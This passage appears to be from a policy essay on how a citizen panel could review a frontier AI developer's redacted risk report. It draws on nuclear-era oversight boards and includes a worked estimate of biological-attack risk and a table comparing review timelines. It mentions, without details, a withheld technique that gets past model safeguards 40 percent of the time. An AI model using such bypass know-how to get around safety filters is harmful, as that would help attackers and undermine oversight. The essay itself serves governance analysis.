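- Cleanup boards dealt mostly with harm that had already happened, and scientists could measure it. The worst AI harms are mostly possibilities, so a panel would be judging forecasts. There is no equivalent of a soil core from Scarboro. Cambridge is a better precedent here, because its board was also considering accidents that had not occurred.
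- The people near Hanford knew things that officials did not, such as what their children drank and when their lambs died. No one town bears the risk from a frontier model. A lottery is a fair way to choose members from a whole country, but it brings no local knowledge, and it leaves out people abroad who face the same danger. Members might instead come from groups that know part of the problem, such as hospital staff who would have to cope with a cyberattack.
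- The Energy Department was a public agency with regulators and courts over it. Newspapers could request its records, and a new secretary could order officials to release them. An AI developer is a private company that can usually end a voluntary review by withdrawing the invitation.
- Developers compete. A panel that reviewed two of them would hold secrets that each wanted to keep from the other, and the companies already give this as a reason to control what evaluators publish.
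- Officials and residents agreed that plutonium was dangerous, although they argued about how much of it mattered. Hatz lists the lack of agreement about AI risks as one of the main differences from the nuclear case. Open disagreement among experts helped the Cambridge board learn, but if the experts on AI disagree about nearly everything, a panel may find it hard to settle on any verdict.

A trade secret about how a company trained a model may become easier to disclose after a few years, when rivals have moved on and it is worth little. Plutonium production figures, by contrast, stayed sensitive for decades, and a method for making a pathogen would too.

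### A 12-member panel and a redacted risk report

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on its newest model and calls the risk of catastrophe "low", but the developer withholds the passages on how well the model can break into computers and how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Real reports have gaps like this. The contents page of one Anthropic risk report lists an appendix only as "Appendix redacted".

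A lay panel can review a company's risk evidence only if someone invites it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers and found that only Anthropic clearly had an oversight body outside its board of directors. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, may request outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A similar trust at the invented company could pick 12 citizens by lottery, pay them, and ask them whether the evidence supports "low" and whether "low" is low enough.

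The withheld passages could change the answer completely. The panel can estimate the danger like this:

expected attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share of those who succeed

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask the model for help with a biological attack, and 1 in 1,000 of those who get help succeed. The public report states that the safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests in the company's standard test. At that rate, 10 people get help, and the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one in a century. But a withheld passage describes a technique that gets past the safeguards 40 percent of the time. If everyone learned it, 400 people would get help, and the expected number would be 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. The public statement is true, but in that case a reader who relied on it would underestimate the expected number of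 attacks by a factor of 40.

The company releases a new model every four months. This is how the timing of earlier reviews compares with that schedule:

| How the panel learns | Precedent | Time | New models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents and questions to experts | Cambridge, 1976 | 5 months | 1 |
| Members with security clearances | Radiation board, legal target | up to 180 days | 1 |
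| Independent technical reviewer | Rocky Flats, $500,000 | 18 months | 4 |
| Independent technical reviewer with staff already in place | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 0 |
| Release of withheld material | Oak Ridge, 1993–1997 | about 4 years | 12 |

Working from public documents, the panel could set a limit on the risk it would accept, such as no more than one expected attack in 50 years. It could compare the report with the previous one and ask who had attacked the safeguards and how much time they had. It could also publish a list of questions that the company refused to answer. But it could conclude only that the model's risk is acceptable if the company's 99 percent holds up against a determined attacker, and it would have no way to learn about the 40 percent.

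Two members might agree to read the withheld passages. If the passages contain only the company's own secrets, a confidentiality agreement would be enough, and they could start within weeks. If the biology passage draws on a classified government assessment, they would need security clearances. Those can easily take a year, despite the 180-day target, and by then the company would have released three more models.

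The two readers would not need technical training to see that 40 percent is worse than 1 percent. If their agreement allowed it, they could announce that the withheld passages do not support the word "low". They could not give the figure, so the other ten members would have to decide whether to take their word. The two readers also could not tell whether the company had measured the 40 percent properly, or whether "1 in 1,000 succeed" was a reasonable guess. If they disagreed, the public would hear both conclusions without the reasons, much as it did when the biosecurity board split 12 to 6 over bird flu.

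An independent technical reviewer could test those assumptions, but at the pace of Rocky Flats, the developer would release four more models before she delivered her findings. Recent AI reviews have been much faster. On May 8, 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR also tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence. But METR had experienced staff and a working relationship with Anthropic. A panel that had to find a reviewer and negotiate access would take longer.

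If each review cost $500,000, reviewing three models a year would cost $1.5 million, about half the 2026 budget for all eight cleanup boards. A frontier developer could probably afford this easily, but its money should pass through someone else, such as the trust, so that the reviewer does not depend on the company for her next job.

The reviewer would be most useful if the panel told her in advance how much risk it would tolerate and asked whether the evidence puts the risk above or below that level. She might answer that the biology risk is above it, the cyber risk is below it, and the company's standard test left out a known way around the safeguards. That answer would not tell an attacker what to do, but the panel could conclude from it that the company should not call the model low-risk. The members could check whether the reviewer had conflicts of interest and received everything she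 asked for, but not whether she had done the technical work correctly. A second, independent reviewer would give them some protection against her mistakes.

The panel could also ask the company to release the results it withheld, but not the methods. If the company published the 40 percent figure without the technique, anyone could redo the calculation, and no one would have to take the panel's verdict on trust. Companies have some tools for sorting passages quickly. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 check a draft risk report for omissions and excessive redaction, which took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The resulting review began with a note that having a Claude model assess Anthropic's work was a conflict of interest. The panel could ask for a list of the passages that such a check flagged, but should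 not treat the check as independent.

Unlike the contractors at Hanford, a company could refuse the panel's request without an official being able to overrule it. It might agree more readily to publish redacted passages after, say, two years, except for details that would still help an attacker. By then six newer models would be out, so the panel could only judge whether the company had been honest about an old one. That judgment would still be useful, because it is close to the review of past conduct that Xiyue thinks suits citizens best. Employees would also have a reason to redact carefully if they knew that strangers would read the redacted passages in two years.

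These routes work better together. The panel could publish its risk tolerance before seeing any evidence, keep a reviewer on a standing contract so that she could start the day a report came out, have two members sit in on her meetings with the company, and revisit expired redactions each year. It could then probably answer the trust's questions before the next model appeared. It still could not stop the company from releasing the model unless the trust, a regulator or a customer as large as the federal government had agreed beforehand to act on the panel's findings.
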